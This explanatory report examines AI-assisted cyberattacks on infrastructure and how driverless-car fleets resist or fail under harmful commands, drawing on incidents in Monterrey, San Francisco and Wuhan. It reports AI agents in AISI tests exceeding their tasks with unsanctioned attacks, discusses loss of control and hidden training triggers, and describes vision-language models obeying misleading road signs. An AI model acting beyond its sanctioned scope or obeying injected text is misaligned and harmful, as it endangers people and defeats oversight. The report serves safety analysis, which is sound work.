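A human attacker can tell an AI system to do harm. In Monterrey, Claude pointed out the industrial gateway, but a person started and directed the intrusion. Companies that run their own models can cut off such users. OpenAI told Infosecurity Magazine that it had banned the accounts involved (*OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*).

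A company has no such control over an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately. Users can often remove its safety training too. AISI found that the best open-weight models it tested performed about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stayed the same, an open-weight model as capable as the first Mythos Preview would appear between August and November 2026. But AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match Mythos Preview's unusually large jump. In a separate assessment, AISI and its American counterpart found that another open-weight model, Kimi K3, still trailed the leading American closed models.

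An attacker can have an AI model without being expert at using it. In its forecast to 2027, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expected that only highly capable states would be able to use AI's full potential in advanced cyber operations in the near term, and that most other groups would adapt existing models. States have the money and engineers for a large attack on physical equipment, but they also have more to fear from retaliation than an anonymous criminal does.

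An AI system might also do harm that nobody requested, such as disrupting infrastructure to gain power for itself (Jackson, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, 2026). *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses the term loss of control for cases in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI and the consequences may be catastrophic. It finds no consensus on which capabilities would lead to loss of control.

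The available evidence concerns AI agents that went beyond their assigned tasks. In 2026 AISI ran 122 cyber tests on seven models. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that two of the models, Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations in 19 instances. AISI knew of no resulting harm. That September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install, so it could reach many machines through one company.

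In AISI's real-world incident, the testers had given the agents a hacking challenge. The results therefore show agents exceeding their instructions, but provide little evidence that an AI system would choose to injure people as a goal of its own. An agent could still injure people without having that goal. Somebody could also plant a harmful instruction without the operator's knowledge, through a hidden trigger added during training or text concealed in a message the agent reads.

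### Does local knowledge still protect equipment?

The evidence supports two views on how long the need for engineering knowledge will hold attackers back. One is that AI is improving so quickly that this barrier will soon fall. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80 percent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, an almost sixfold increase each year. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months, or a little under threefold growth each year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

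AISI measures task length by the time a human expert would need. Only six tasks in the set take eight hours or more, so the estimates for the best models are very uncertain. AISI does not know whether the latest jump is the start of a faster trend, but within about a month, a newer version of one model solved Cooling Tower, a previously unsolved range. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 came close to finishing The Last Ones on average. If models continue to improve like this, they may be able to work through manuals and wiring diagrams as easily as other text.

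On the other reading, much of what an attacker needs isn't written down. A building's drawings may be decades out of date, and only the maintenance staff may know that a contractor once connected a fan to the wrong controller. A model would lack this information even if it had every manual. It could send commands and observe the effects, but each unexpected movement of a damper or door might alert somebody. This reading fits the NCSC's forecast that, up to 2027, AI will improve existing methods of attack rather than create new ones. It also fits the Monterrey incident, in which Claude gained control of an office network but could not get past a login page.

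The ranges and the intrusions leave open how much AI systems can do against physical controls. The first Cooling Tower runs ended before reaching the control system, and the later successes involved one simulated site without defenders. In Monterrey the attacker never reached the equipment, so it is unknown whether Claude could have used that equipment to do damage.

A better study would test the same model on many control systems from different manufacturers, with active defenders and some documents missing or wrong. The need for local knowledge would be a weak barrier if the model succeeded almost as often on unfamiliar equipment and needed little extra time for each new site. It would be a real barrier if the model kept getting through the office network but then stalled or set off alarms at the controls.

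Real attacks could also help settle the question, but they would do more harm. The clearest sign would be attackers with no engineering background using AI to cause the physical damage they intended at several sites with different equipment. A single success might mean only that they had found an easy target. If AI-assisted break-ins became common over several years but damage to equipment stayed rare, that would support the second reading, provided the attackers were trying to cause damage and not just steal data.

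The disagreement matters more for buildings than for robotaxis. Two buildings with the same controller may use it to run different equipment, so an attacker has to study each building separately. The cars in a robotaxi fleet are nearly identical, so what an attacker learns about one will mostly apply to the rest. Robotaxi passengers' safety therefore depends less on what the attacker doesn't know than on the operator's security and how the car responds to a dangerous command.

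## How a driverless car decides to move, and what blocks a dangerous command

A driverless car's software chooses the next movement many times a second, mostly from the car's own sensor readings. Suppose a robotaxi is traveling at 50 km/h (31 mph) toward a parked delivery van, and a cyclist ahead is about to swing out around the van.

### From sensors to brakes

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) divides the software's work into perception, prediction, planning and control. Perception combines readings from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) to identify the van, the cyclist and the lane. Prediction estimates where the cyclist will go over the next few seconds. Planning works out a path and speed that avoid a collision and obey traffic law, for example by slowing down to let the cyclist pass the van first. Control turns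 the plan into steering, acceleration and braking.

The cycle then starts again with fresh readings, so an error in one cycle often disappears in the next. If a glitch hides the cyclist for a tenth of a second, the car travels about 1.4 meters before the software can react. An error usually has to last longer than a tenth of a second to cause a crash.

The software also assigns a confidence level to what it detects and predicts. If that level falls too low, the car tries to reach a minimal risk condition, but the maneuver to get there still requires working sensors. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) argue in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* that a car that brakes without analyzing its surroundings is not performing a minimal risk maneuver, even if it happens to end up somewhere safe.

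A harmful input can enter at any stage. False data in perception might hide a person, and a false instruction in planning might steer the car into one. A command sent straight to the steering or brakes would skip both stages, so less software could catch it. Some newer systems merge the stages into one learned model that turns camera images into driving actions. Engineers may find it harder to add checks to such a model, because it doesn't have to produce a list of detected objects for another program to inspect.

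### Where outside data comes in

Several kinds of data from outside the car can influence its movements.

| Source | What false data could change | Next barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Map | Expected lanes, signals and speed limits | Live sensor readings that contradict the map |
| Dispatch service and passenger app | Destination, stops, door locks | The planning software, which still chooses each movement |
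| Remote assistance | A suggested path, or the interpretation of a scene | On-board checks that can reject the suggestion |
| Remote driving | Steering and speed | Limits on speed and on when a human may take over |
| Over-the-air update | Any software it replaces, possibly including the checks | Signature check, then any safeguard the update cannot alter |
| Road scene | What the software detects and how it interprets it | Other types of sensor, and a separate collision check |

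Dispatch data has a limited effect because it describes only the journey, and the car chooses each movement itself. A false destination could send a car across town, but the planning software would still have to find a clear path along every street. Map errors can be more serious when the sensors detect little that could reveal them, for example when the map gives the wrong speed limit and no nearby sign shows the right one.

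An update is the most powerful of these inputs because it can replace both the planning software and the checks on it. A signature proves only who sent the update, not that it is safe. If one update can rewrite every safeguard in a car, then the safeguards, no matter how many there are, amount to a single barrier against an attacker who can issue updates.

### Remote assistance and remote driving

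The engineering body SAE International distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving in J3016, its standard on driving automation. As Brettin and colleagues quote the standard, a person who remotely does even part of the steering, braking or accelerating in real time is driving.

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven American companies whether their remote staff could only advise a driverless vehicle or could also drive it. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff could only advise. Five others gave much the same answer, but Tesla said that its staff could also drive a car in rare cases. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Markey's office, compares the replies and adds figures from later correspondence. The signal delays in the table are one-way, in milliseconds (ms).

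| Company | Can a distant human drive the vehicle? | Signal delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Not given |
| May Mobility | No | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms |
| Motional | No | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to the car |
| Nuro | No | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph | Not given |
| Waymo | No, but staff can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph | 150 ms from US centers, 250 ms from abroad |
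| Zoox | No | At worst 333 ms |

Waymo developed its 2 mph prompt to move a stopped car out of a lane on a fast road, and as of February had used it only in training. In its letter, Waymo also contrasts itself with other American and Chinese companies, which it suggests use remote driving. Waymo is a competitor, so its remark is weak evidence of what the Chinese operators do, and the senator did not write to them.

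Delay matters more in remote driving than in remote assistance. The senator's office cites research suggesting that remote driving can become dangerous at a delay of 300 ms. With that delay, a car at 50 km/h would travel about 4 meters before its remote driver saw a cyclist swerve, and farther before the driver's command to brake reached the car.

Tesla's letter lists several limits on its remote drivers. They can take control only at 2 mph or less, and only after the car's driving system has checked the connection quality and the health of the car's own systems and granted access. Remote driving is capped at 10 mph (16 km/h), a speed at which a car has about a tenth of the kinetic energy it has at 50 km/h. An attacker who misused remote driving could still run somebody over, but could not cause a high-speed crash without defeating the cap.

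Remote assistants have less power than remote drivers, partly because they usually respond only when a car sends a request. Waymo reported about 70 assistants on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars. Each request goes to an available assistant, who returns to a general pool after answering. An intruder using one assistant's account could therefore advise only the cars assigned to that account. Someone who controlled the whole service might answer every request, but each car would still check the answer.

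A car can check both the sender and the content of a message. May Mobility requires a digital certificate for connections to its vehicles and blocks expired or unauthorized commands. A stolen credential might defeat the check on the sender, and the car would then depend on software that compares the message with what its sensors detect. In one example from Waymo, a car waited to take a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it, then took the path once the road was clear.

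In six of the seven letters, the companies promise that their vehicles can reject unsafe advice. Tesla instead describes limits on what its staff can command. The senator's office doubts the promise because a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. The National Transportation Safety Board, the American accident investigator, examined that case.

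The senator's office does not explain why the software accepted the advice. The software may have checked for objects in the car's path and found none, since the road beside the bus was empty. Such a check can reject a path through a cyclist but may miss a traffic law meant to protect a child who might step out a moment later. If so, the software is better at blocking a plainly dangerous path than at catching a wrong description of the scene.

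The problem with school buses also continued after Waymo changed its software. *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that in November federal regulators were investigating whether the fix had worked, in an inquiry covering nearly 2,900 robotaxis. The case suggests that an error shared by an operator's cars may be hard to remove, even when nobody has attacked them.

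None of the seven companies would disclose how often its vehicles receive human help. Motional said only that help with unusual stationary obstacles had fallen from about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6 percent. The kind of help its cars need has changed, but the total could have risen or fallen. Waymo argued that the number of requests reveals little about performance, because its cars resolve most of them before an assistant replies. The rate would still help outsiders estimate how many cars might get stuck if an assistance service failed. In March 2026, Markey urged federal safety officials to investigate the companies' practices, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

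Several companies said that their vehicles would reach a safe stop without help if the connection failed. Waymo's cars, for instance, can keep driving until they find an appropriate place to pull over. Brettin and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a human guides a car through a construction site that its software was not designed to handle. If the link fails partway through, the software may not be able to stop the car safely there.

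The four researchers would allow remote operation only where the car can still perform a minimal risk maneuver on its own, using a dedicated system if necessary. One of them works for Vay, a remote-driving company. The rule would restrict where such a company could operate, but a car would still have a way to stop if its connection were jammed or broken.

### The driving controls and the car's other networks

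In 2015, two security researchers gained access to a Jeep Cherokee through its entertainment system and remotely interfered with its controls on an American highway. The driver was a journalist who had agreed to the demonstration. Fiat Chrysler, the manufacturer, then recalled about 1.4 million vehicles for a software update. Vivek and colleagues mention demonstrations from 2015 and 2016 in which hackers controlled a connected vehicle's brakes, acceleration and steering.

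The recall covered the 1.4 million vehicles that needed the repair, but the demonstration involved one car, and nobody showed that all of them could be taken over together. The Cherokee also relied on a human driver and had no planning software that could have blocked a harmful command. A modern robotaxi may have better internal barriers, but it has more outside connections and nobody in the driver's seat.

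An entertainment system needs outside data, so a sensible design separates it from the brakes. A gateway between the car's internal networks can pass only approved messages. It might let the entertainment unit read the car's speed but block any command from that unit to the brakes. This separation depends on every permitted connection behaving as its designers expected. The faulty Jeep update of October 2025 was to the entertainment system, yet it could lead to a loss of drive power without any attacker.

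Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice president of vehicle engineering, told senators in February 2026 that the controls for acceleration, braking and steering were in a central layer that "cannot be accessed from outside the vehicle," according to Futurism's *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention*. Tesla acknowledged in a letter the following month that remote staff could drive a car at up to 10 mph. Both statements can be true if the remote driver's commands go through the car's driving system, which then operates the controls. But in that case some commands from outside still affect the steering and brakes, and safety depends on the software that limits those commands.

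Aurora similarly says that neither its staff nor outsiders can control its trucks remotely, because the driving system offers no remote control of steering, braking or acceleration. Leaving out that function removes the most direct route for an intruder, but it doesn't prove that there are no others, since Fiat Chrysler also sold the Cherokee that was hacked in 2015 without a remote-driving function.

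The letters contain little independent evidence about these barriers. Waymo cites a 2025 audit of its remote assistance program, including its cybersecurity, by TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company. The auditors examined training and daily operations and confirmed that the work met an industry definition of remote assistance. Waymo's summary does not mention any attempt to hack into a car. Nuro says that publishing more detail about its technology could create security vulnerabilities. That concern is reasonable, but without more detail the public has to rely on the company's word.

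### Checks that can overrule the driving software

If a dangerous command gets through the network barriers, or the planning software itself produces a harmful plan, another system in the car has to detect the problem and intervene.

Backup steering and brakes protect mainly against broken parts. They do little against a bad command, because neither the main brake nor the backup helps if the software doesn't command braking, and a second steering motor will turn to the same wrong angle as the first.

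An independent collision-avoidance layer deals with bad commands more directly. It is a second, usually simpler program that checks for an imminent collision and can apply the brakes even when the planning software is commanding the car to continue. It should share as little as possible with the main system, because a layer that received its list of objects from the main perception software would miss the same hidden cyclist.

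Test results for such a layer can also be falsely reassuring. Suppose it prevents 99 percent of collisions across a wide range of tests. If 1,000 cars each faced a different, randomly chosen hazard, about ten would still crash. If all 1,000 faced the same hazard, and it was one the layer always misses, they would all crash. An attacker would look for such a hazard, whereas accidents involve a more varied mix.

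Designers can let the layer brake but never accelerate or steer, which limits the damage it could do itself. It may still brake hard in traffic unnecessarily, for example in reaction to a plastic bag or a cloud of steam, and a very sensitive layer might stop a fleet repeatedly. If the designers make it less sensitive, it will miss more real dangers.

The seven letters do not describe a separate collision-avoidance layer or backup steering and brakes, though Waymo mentions redundant computers, sensors and software, and Nuro refers to several independent layers of protection. Markey had asked about remote assistance, so the missing detail does not mean that the companies lack this equipment or refused to describe it. But the letters don't give enough information to judge how well a robotaxi would resist a harmful command from its own planning software.

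A robotaxi passenger may be unable to intervene. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reports that American regulators are clearing the way for robotaxis without steering wheels and eventually without brake pedals. Even in a car with both, the passenger may be sitting in the back. A robotaxi therefore needs another safeguard against bad commands, which a driver could sometimes correct in an ordinary connected car.

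### Misleading signs and written text

An attacker can influence a car without entering its networks by changing what its sensors detect. Earlier experiments misled driving systems with patterns on the road, false laser signals and specially shaped objects. These methods interfere mainly with perception. Researchers have since found that vision-language models, which interpret images and text together and can give driving instructions in words, may treat writing in the scene as an instruction.

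In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this weakness on DriveLM, a research system that asks a model a series of questions about camera images before it chooses an action. They digitally added misleading signs to recorded road scenes and counted how often the model chose the action they wanted. They also printed signs for a small robotic vehicle in a laboratory, where another robot blocked the way and the correct command was to stop. The road-scene figures below come from images the researchers had not used to design the signs.

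| Model and setting | Wrong action without a misleading sign | Wrong action with one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, recorded road scenes | 2% | 82% |
| InternVL, recorded road scenes | 33% | 51% |
| GPT-4o, laboratory robot | 4% | 88–93% |
| InternVL, laboratory robot | 17% | 42–54% |

GPT-4o was the more accurate model when there was no misleading sign, but it was also easier to mislead. Burbano and colleagues attribute this to its better reading of text. In one laboratory test, GPT-4o identified that moving forward could cause a collision but still told the robot to proceed because of the sign. Better perception would not have fixed that error, because the model had already detected the obstacle.

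InternVL's results are harder to interpret. It chose the researchers' intended wrong action in a third of the recorded scenes even when no sign was present, so part of its apparent vulnerability may be poor driving judgment. The uncertainty around both of its road-scene figures is also about 15 percentage points.

The researchers tested general-purpose models, GPT-4o and a small version of InternVL, rather than a production robotaxi. Both models were old by late 2026. The researchers could query the models repeatedly while designing the signs, and they assumed that an attacker would know the model's instructions. An outsider might not have that access to a robotaxi company's software. Simple signs failed in some early trials, so holding up a written order will not reliably control even these research systems.

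The experiment measured only the models' commands, so it does not show whether a separate collision check would have prevented a crash. A robotaxi might still detect a person with lidar or radar after its language model accepted a false instruction. That would help only if the program using those readings could override the model's command.

Burbano and colleagues suggest filtering suspicious text and training models to resist it. They reject the simpler solution of ignoring all written instructions, because a car may need to obey a road worker's handwritten sign. They want the model to judge whether an instruction is appropriate where it appears, which is much harder than reading it.

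A sign, like any roadside trigger, affects only the cars that pass it, so it is a poor way to cause a coordinated failure. More signs could affect more cars, but someone would have to place them all, and the operator might pause the service after the first odd incidents.

### Stopping many cars or striking many people

There is much stronger evidence that a single cause can stop many driverless cars than that it can make them hit people. Tandon and colleagues list a 2023 case in which about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach neighborhood. There is no known case in which a shared fault or an attacker made many driverless cars hit people.

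The difference arises largely because designers treat stopping as the safe response to many kinds of trouble. A lost connection, a failed sensor or a suspicious message may each make a car stop, so an attacker who wants cars to stop may only need to trigger one of these protections. Vivek and colleagues mention a proposal for cars to disable themselves when they detect an intrusion. That could protect people from a single hijacked car, but if many cars detected an intrusion at once, they could all stop.

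To make a car hit someone, an attacker has to produce a harmful movement and keep the safeguards from correcting it. A person also has to be in the car's path and unable to get away. Repeating this across a fleet is harder because the cars are in different surroundings. The same steering command sent to 1,000 cars might turn some toward people and others toward walls or empty lanes.

Silwal, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Cybersecurity Risks and Traffic Impact in Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated nine connected cars following one another in a single lane. When false data or altered commands made a car speed up, it hit the car ahead between 5 and 53 seconds after the attack began. When the attack slowed a car down, there were no collisions, and the car behind arrived 4 to 11 seconds late.

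The simulation shows what could happen after the barriers have failed, but not how likely they are to fail. Silwal and colleagues assumed that the attacker had compromised both the radio link and the car's own sensors. Their model had no pedestrians, lane changes or separate emergency braking. It also had no reaction time, which made sudden slowing look safer than it would be on a street with human drivers. Brettin and colleagues describe an earlier simulation, by some of the same group, in which a remotely driven car on a city street lost its connection and braked in a straight line. The researchers judged the maneuver unsafe because of the vehicle behind.

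The other evidence of harmful movements also doesn't show a robotaxi fleet moving dangerously all at once. The 2015 Jeep demonstration involved one car with a human driver, and *CHAI* used recorded images and a small robot. The school bus incidents involved a real fleet on public roads, but the cars made a dangerous mistake in a particular situation and did not all act at the same time.

A car with several barriers can still be less safe than it seems. Suppose an attack must get past four independent barriers, each of which stops nine attempts out of ten. One attempt in 10,000 would succeed. If the car installed a malicious update that disabled three of the barriers, one attempt in ten would succeed. Every other car that installed the update would lose the same three barriers.

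Whether many cars could strike people therefore depends less on feeding individual cars false information than on control of a system they all rely on, such as the update service. Even then, a braking system that the update could not alter might prevent many of the collisions. The operators' letters to Markey do not show whether their cars have one.

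## When a safe stop becomes the danger

To reach a minimal risk condition, a driverless car slows down, pulls over if it can, stops and turns on its hazard lights. Tandon and colleagues point out that this response assumes that a car is less likely to hit anything if it moves less, and that the traffic around it can cope with a stationary car. The second assumption depends on how many cars stop, where, and for how long. One car stopped on the shoulder of a quiet road hardly matters, but a hundred stopped in a city's traffic lanes can delay an ambulance even if none of them hits anything.

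Regulators have given much more thought to how a car reaches this state than to how it leaves. In *Automated vehicles*, Kröger and Brettin (2026) reviewed European, German, Swiss and American rules along with the main technical standards. Under the EU rules, a car may move again only after its own checks or a human operator confirm that the cause of the stop has gone. The international standard ISO 23793-1 always requires human involvement before a car resumes. Kröger and Brettin found no instructions for taking the car away if the cause persists. They add that "minimal" risk is only the lowest risk available at that moment, which may still be high.

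One proposal is to judge a driverless car's safe stops by how often they happen, how risky the stopping place is, and how quickly someone resolves them. A coordinated failure can worsen all three, because many cars stop at once, wherever they are, and then wait for the same few people to help.

### San Francisco, December 2025

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation contributed to a power cut across about a third of San Francisco. The utility, PG&E, said the outage began at 1:09 p.m., according to Smart Cities Dive. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi passenger services, that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

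Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but in some cases a car sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for the answer. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking the cars or calling them back to its depots. SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that the confirmation requests dated from its early deployment and that it was now adapting them to its current scale.

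Waymo logged 1,593 stops in the affected area that lasted two minutes or more and in which a car needed outside help, nearly two for every car. In more than 96 percent of them, the car drove on by itself. People retrieved the car in the rest, at most 64 cases. Waymo cautions that the total includes stops with ordinary causes, such as a congested merge, so it overstates the number of cars stuck at dark signals.

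*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of them involved more than one car. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. The agency believes its staff recorded only some of the incidents because they had more urgent work. It also says it cannot easily separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout.

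Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times that afternoon and evening. They spent most of the calls' combined 2 hours and 36 minutes on hold. One person stayed on the line for 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that a Waymo manager later accepted full responsibility for the communication gaps.

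The backlog does not explain every stopped car. Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours, yet the first fire crew to reach the substation, at 2:20 p.m., found a Waymo car blocking traffic there. CBS News attributes the stoppage to a mobile network failure that cut the cars off from their base, but Waymo's filing describes requests that got through and waited too long for an answer. The filing is the more direct source, although the network may also have failed in places.

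The judge in the California Public Utilities Commission's rulemaking asked about the stoppages, and Waymo argued that the outage raised no safety issue for the rulemaking. The Commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal issued that September, covers exemptions, permits, operating areas, airports and purpose-built vehicles, but has no section on the stoppages. The figures above therefore come from a company that wants lighter rules and a city that wants stricter ones, and are not a regulator's findings.

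### Too many requests at once

A fleet can run out of human help even when nothing in any car has broken. Suppose that 800 cars each ask for help once an hour, and that each answer takes 30 seconds. That adds up to 400 minutes of work every hour, which keeps about 7 people busy. If a blackout makes each car ask every five minutes, the fleet needs 80 people.

A small shortage of staff does limited harm, because a car that is already waiting makes no new requests. With 70 assistants, about 100 of the 800 cars would be waiting at any moment, for an average of 43 seconds each. But with 35 assistants, about 450 cars would be waiting, for more than six minutes each. If confusing scenes made each answer take a minute instead of 30 seconds, the fleet would need about 160 assistants to avoid a queue.

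The second case may be more realistic, since Waymo's roughly 70 assistants serve its whole fleet and cannot all help cars in one city. Kröger and Brettin also expect remote operators to make more errors when demand suddenly surges after a long quiet period.

Waymo has since tried to reduce the number of requests. Staff now get an internal alert when requests about dark signals jump, and the company can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there need fewer confirmations. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that the cars would be safer with less human interference.

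Backup staff can handle only as many requests at once as the operator planned for. Cars that decide for themselves don't have to wait for staff, but if their shared software misjudges intersections with dead traffic lights, every car will make the same mistake, some of them while moving. A sensible compromise might be to let a car that has waited too long leave the intersection and park without permission, though it would still need a clear path and somewhere to park.

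### Wuhan, March 2026

At 8:57 p.m. on March 31, 2026, police in Wuhan, China, began to receive calls about Baidu Apollo Go robotaxis that had stopped in the road and could not move. According to HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*, the police provisionally blamed a system fault and said all the passengers had got out safely and nobody was hurt.

Reuters (2026) cites a traffic police officer who said the fault affected at least 100 cars. Other press accounts range from 80 to about 200. Apollo Go had about 400 cars in Wuhan, according to the Hong Kong news report *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026), so between a fifth and a half of the local fleet stopped.

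Some of the cars stopped on ring roads and elevated highways. HK01 reported that a passenger named Lu sat for nearly two hours in the middle of an elevated road while trucks sped past on both sides. The emergency button did not connect him to anyone. At about 10 p.m. the car drove itself to the shoulder, but he saw no safe way to leave on foot until the police and an Apollo Go driver arrived at about 11. Another passenger reached an agent within seconds, learned that he could get out, and walked away, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

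*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, reports that the stopped cars also caused several rear-end collisions. Such collisions at highway speed can kill people, so one evening without injuries is weak evidence that a mass stop on fast roads is safe.

Reports give two explanations for the stoppage. The article on 凤凰网 attributes it to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud service, which made the cars seek a minimal risk condition where they were. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, citing Nikkei Asia and Reuters, reports a preliminary official finding that a Baidu engineer had, without authorization, ordered the moving cars to stop and collect data. Carscoops gives much the same account, citing an unnamed source. Customer service agents told passengers that the network had failed, which fits the first explanation, but agents answering calls in the first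 hour may not have known the cause.

The investigators' final report was due by the end of May. In September FintecDaily wrote that Baidu had still not disclosed the specific cause or what it had changed.

If the connection failed, the cars worked as designed, but the design was wrong for an elevated highway. If an engineer stopped them, they carried out a genuine command from their own operator, and no safeguard kept them from stopping in fast traffic. In that case, Wuhan would be the closest real example of a fleet-wide stop command, though one issued by mistake.

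In response, China paused new permits for driverless cars and officials told local governments to check their pilot programs, according to Bloomberg, as cited in the Hong Kong report. Apollo Go stayed off Wuhan's streets for about four months before returning to three districts in August, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). A draft mandatory national standard, completed in June, would require a driverless car to respond safely with its own systems when its connection is unstable or remote assistance fails. That would address a lost connection but do little about a valid command to stop.

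### How many stopped cars block a city

Both stoppages were local. To estimate how many stopped cars would cut a whole city into pieces, Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019), in *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, used percolation theory, the mathematics of how scattered obstacles join into a barrier. As in the group's 2017 simulation of hacked cars, the disabled cars block a road when they happen to line up across every lane. If they stop at random positions, the probability of a blockage is

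P = 1 − [1 − ((s/L)(2 − s/L))^(ℓ−1)]^((Lρ)^ℓ)

where L is the length of the road, ℓ the number of lanes and ρ the number of disabled cars per kilometer in each lane. The remaining term, s, is the smallest distance between the centers of two stopped cars in neighboring lanes that still lets a third car weave between them. Vivek and colleagues set it at 14 meters.

On a two-lane road 1 km long with six disabled cars in each lane, the chance that a given car in the left lane is within 14 meters of a given car in the right lane is 0.014 × 1.986, or about 2.8 percent. There are 6 × 6 = 36 such pairs, and the formula treats them as independent. The chance that no pair blocks the road is 0.972 to the 36th power, or 36 percent, so the chance that the road is blocked is 64 percent.

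With three lanes, a barrier needs a car in each lane, and both neighboring pairs must be close together. The probability for any one set of three cars falls to 0.028 squared, or about 0.08 percent. There are 216 such sets, which gives 15 percent for the whole road. The same calculation for other densities gives these results:

| Disabled cars per km in each lane | Two-lane road blocked | Three-lane road blocked |
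|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 11% | 0.6% |
| 6 | 64% | 15% |
| 13 | 99% | 82% |

An extra lane helps a great deal at low densities but much less at high ones. One stopped car is enough to block a single-lane road.

Vivek and colleagues then applied the formula to a street map of Manhattan. Up to about 10 disabled cars per kilometer of lane, nearly every hospital and fire station remained reachable from anywhere on the island. At about 13, the street network broke into separate pieces of similar size, and access to emergency services fell sharply. Above about 20, almost every road was blocked. Above about 30, a hospital could be reached only from the intersection where it stood.

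Today's robotaxi fleets are too small to do this. In the Manhattan model, 2,500 disabled cars left more than 95 percent of the street network connected. San Francisco's outage involved 829 Waymo cars over an afternoon and evening, and most kept moving. In Wuhan, 100 to 200 cars stopped in a service area of about 3,000 square kilometers. Fleets several times larger could come closer to the threshold in a dense district. Ordinary connected cars, which have human drivers, are already numerous enough. More than 40 million are on American roads, according to the paper.

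A neighborhood can be cut off even well below the threshold. In one run of the model, 2,500 disabled cars spread at random over Manhattan blocked more than 70 percent of the roads in the area just south of Central Park.

The model fits the group's own traffic simulations closely, and it also worked when the researchers picked "disabled" cars at random from recorded positions of real American traffic. Its main weakness is that it assumes every disabled car stops instantly in its lane and stays there. A real robotaxi may pull over first, and most of the cars in San Francisco drove on within hours. The model also exaggerates the disruption by ignoring that tow trucks can remove cars and ambulances can drive on the sidewalk.

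The formula assumes that cars stop at random positions, so it can overestimate or underestimate the blockage. Robotaxis gather near depots and in busy districts, so they could block a few streets more thoroughly than the formula predicts and leave the rest of the city open. The model also covers only the stretches between intersections, but in San Francisco many robotaxis stopped in intersections, where a single car can obstruct two streets.

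### Blocked ambulances and fire engines

Stopped cars can harm people without bringing a whole city to a halt. San Francisco's fire dispatch records contain three cases from December 20 in which Waymo cars interfered with fire department crews. At the substation, firefighters had to move a Waymo that was blocking other units. An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. encountered a disabled Waymo on its route and arrived 40 minutes late. Soon afterward, another Waymo stopped a fire engine on its way to a burning building in Chinatown.

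In the Chinatown case, dispatchers messaged the robotaxi companies at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m. to keep their cars out of the area. At 5:43 they called Waymo's hotline about the car blocking all of Grant Avenue, and ten minutes later one dispatcher was still on hold. The messages could keep other cars away, but they did nothing to clear one that was already stuck.

The fire department received 801 calls in the 24 hours starting that morning, 58 percent more than usual. The three recorded cases are a small share of those calls, even if the city missed some. But a 40-minute delay would almost certainly kill a patient whose heart has stopped. The city's filing does not record what happened to the person waiting for the ambulance.

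Waymo knew of two times emergency crews had moved its cars by hand, but the city's records show at least four. In January a Waymo representative told the Commission that first responders had been obstructed in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

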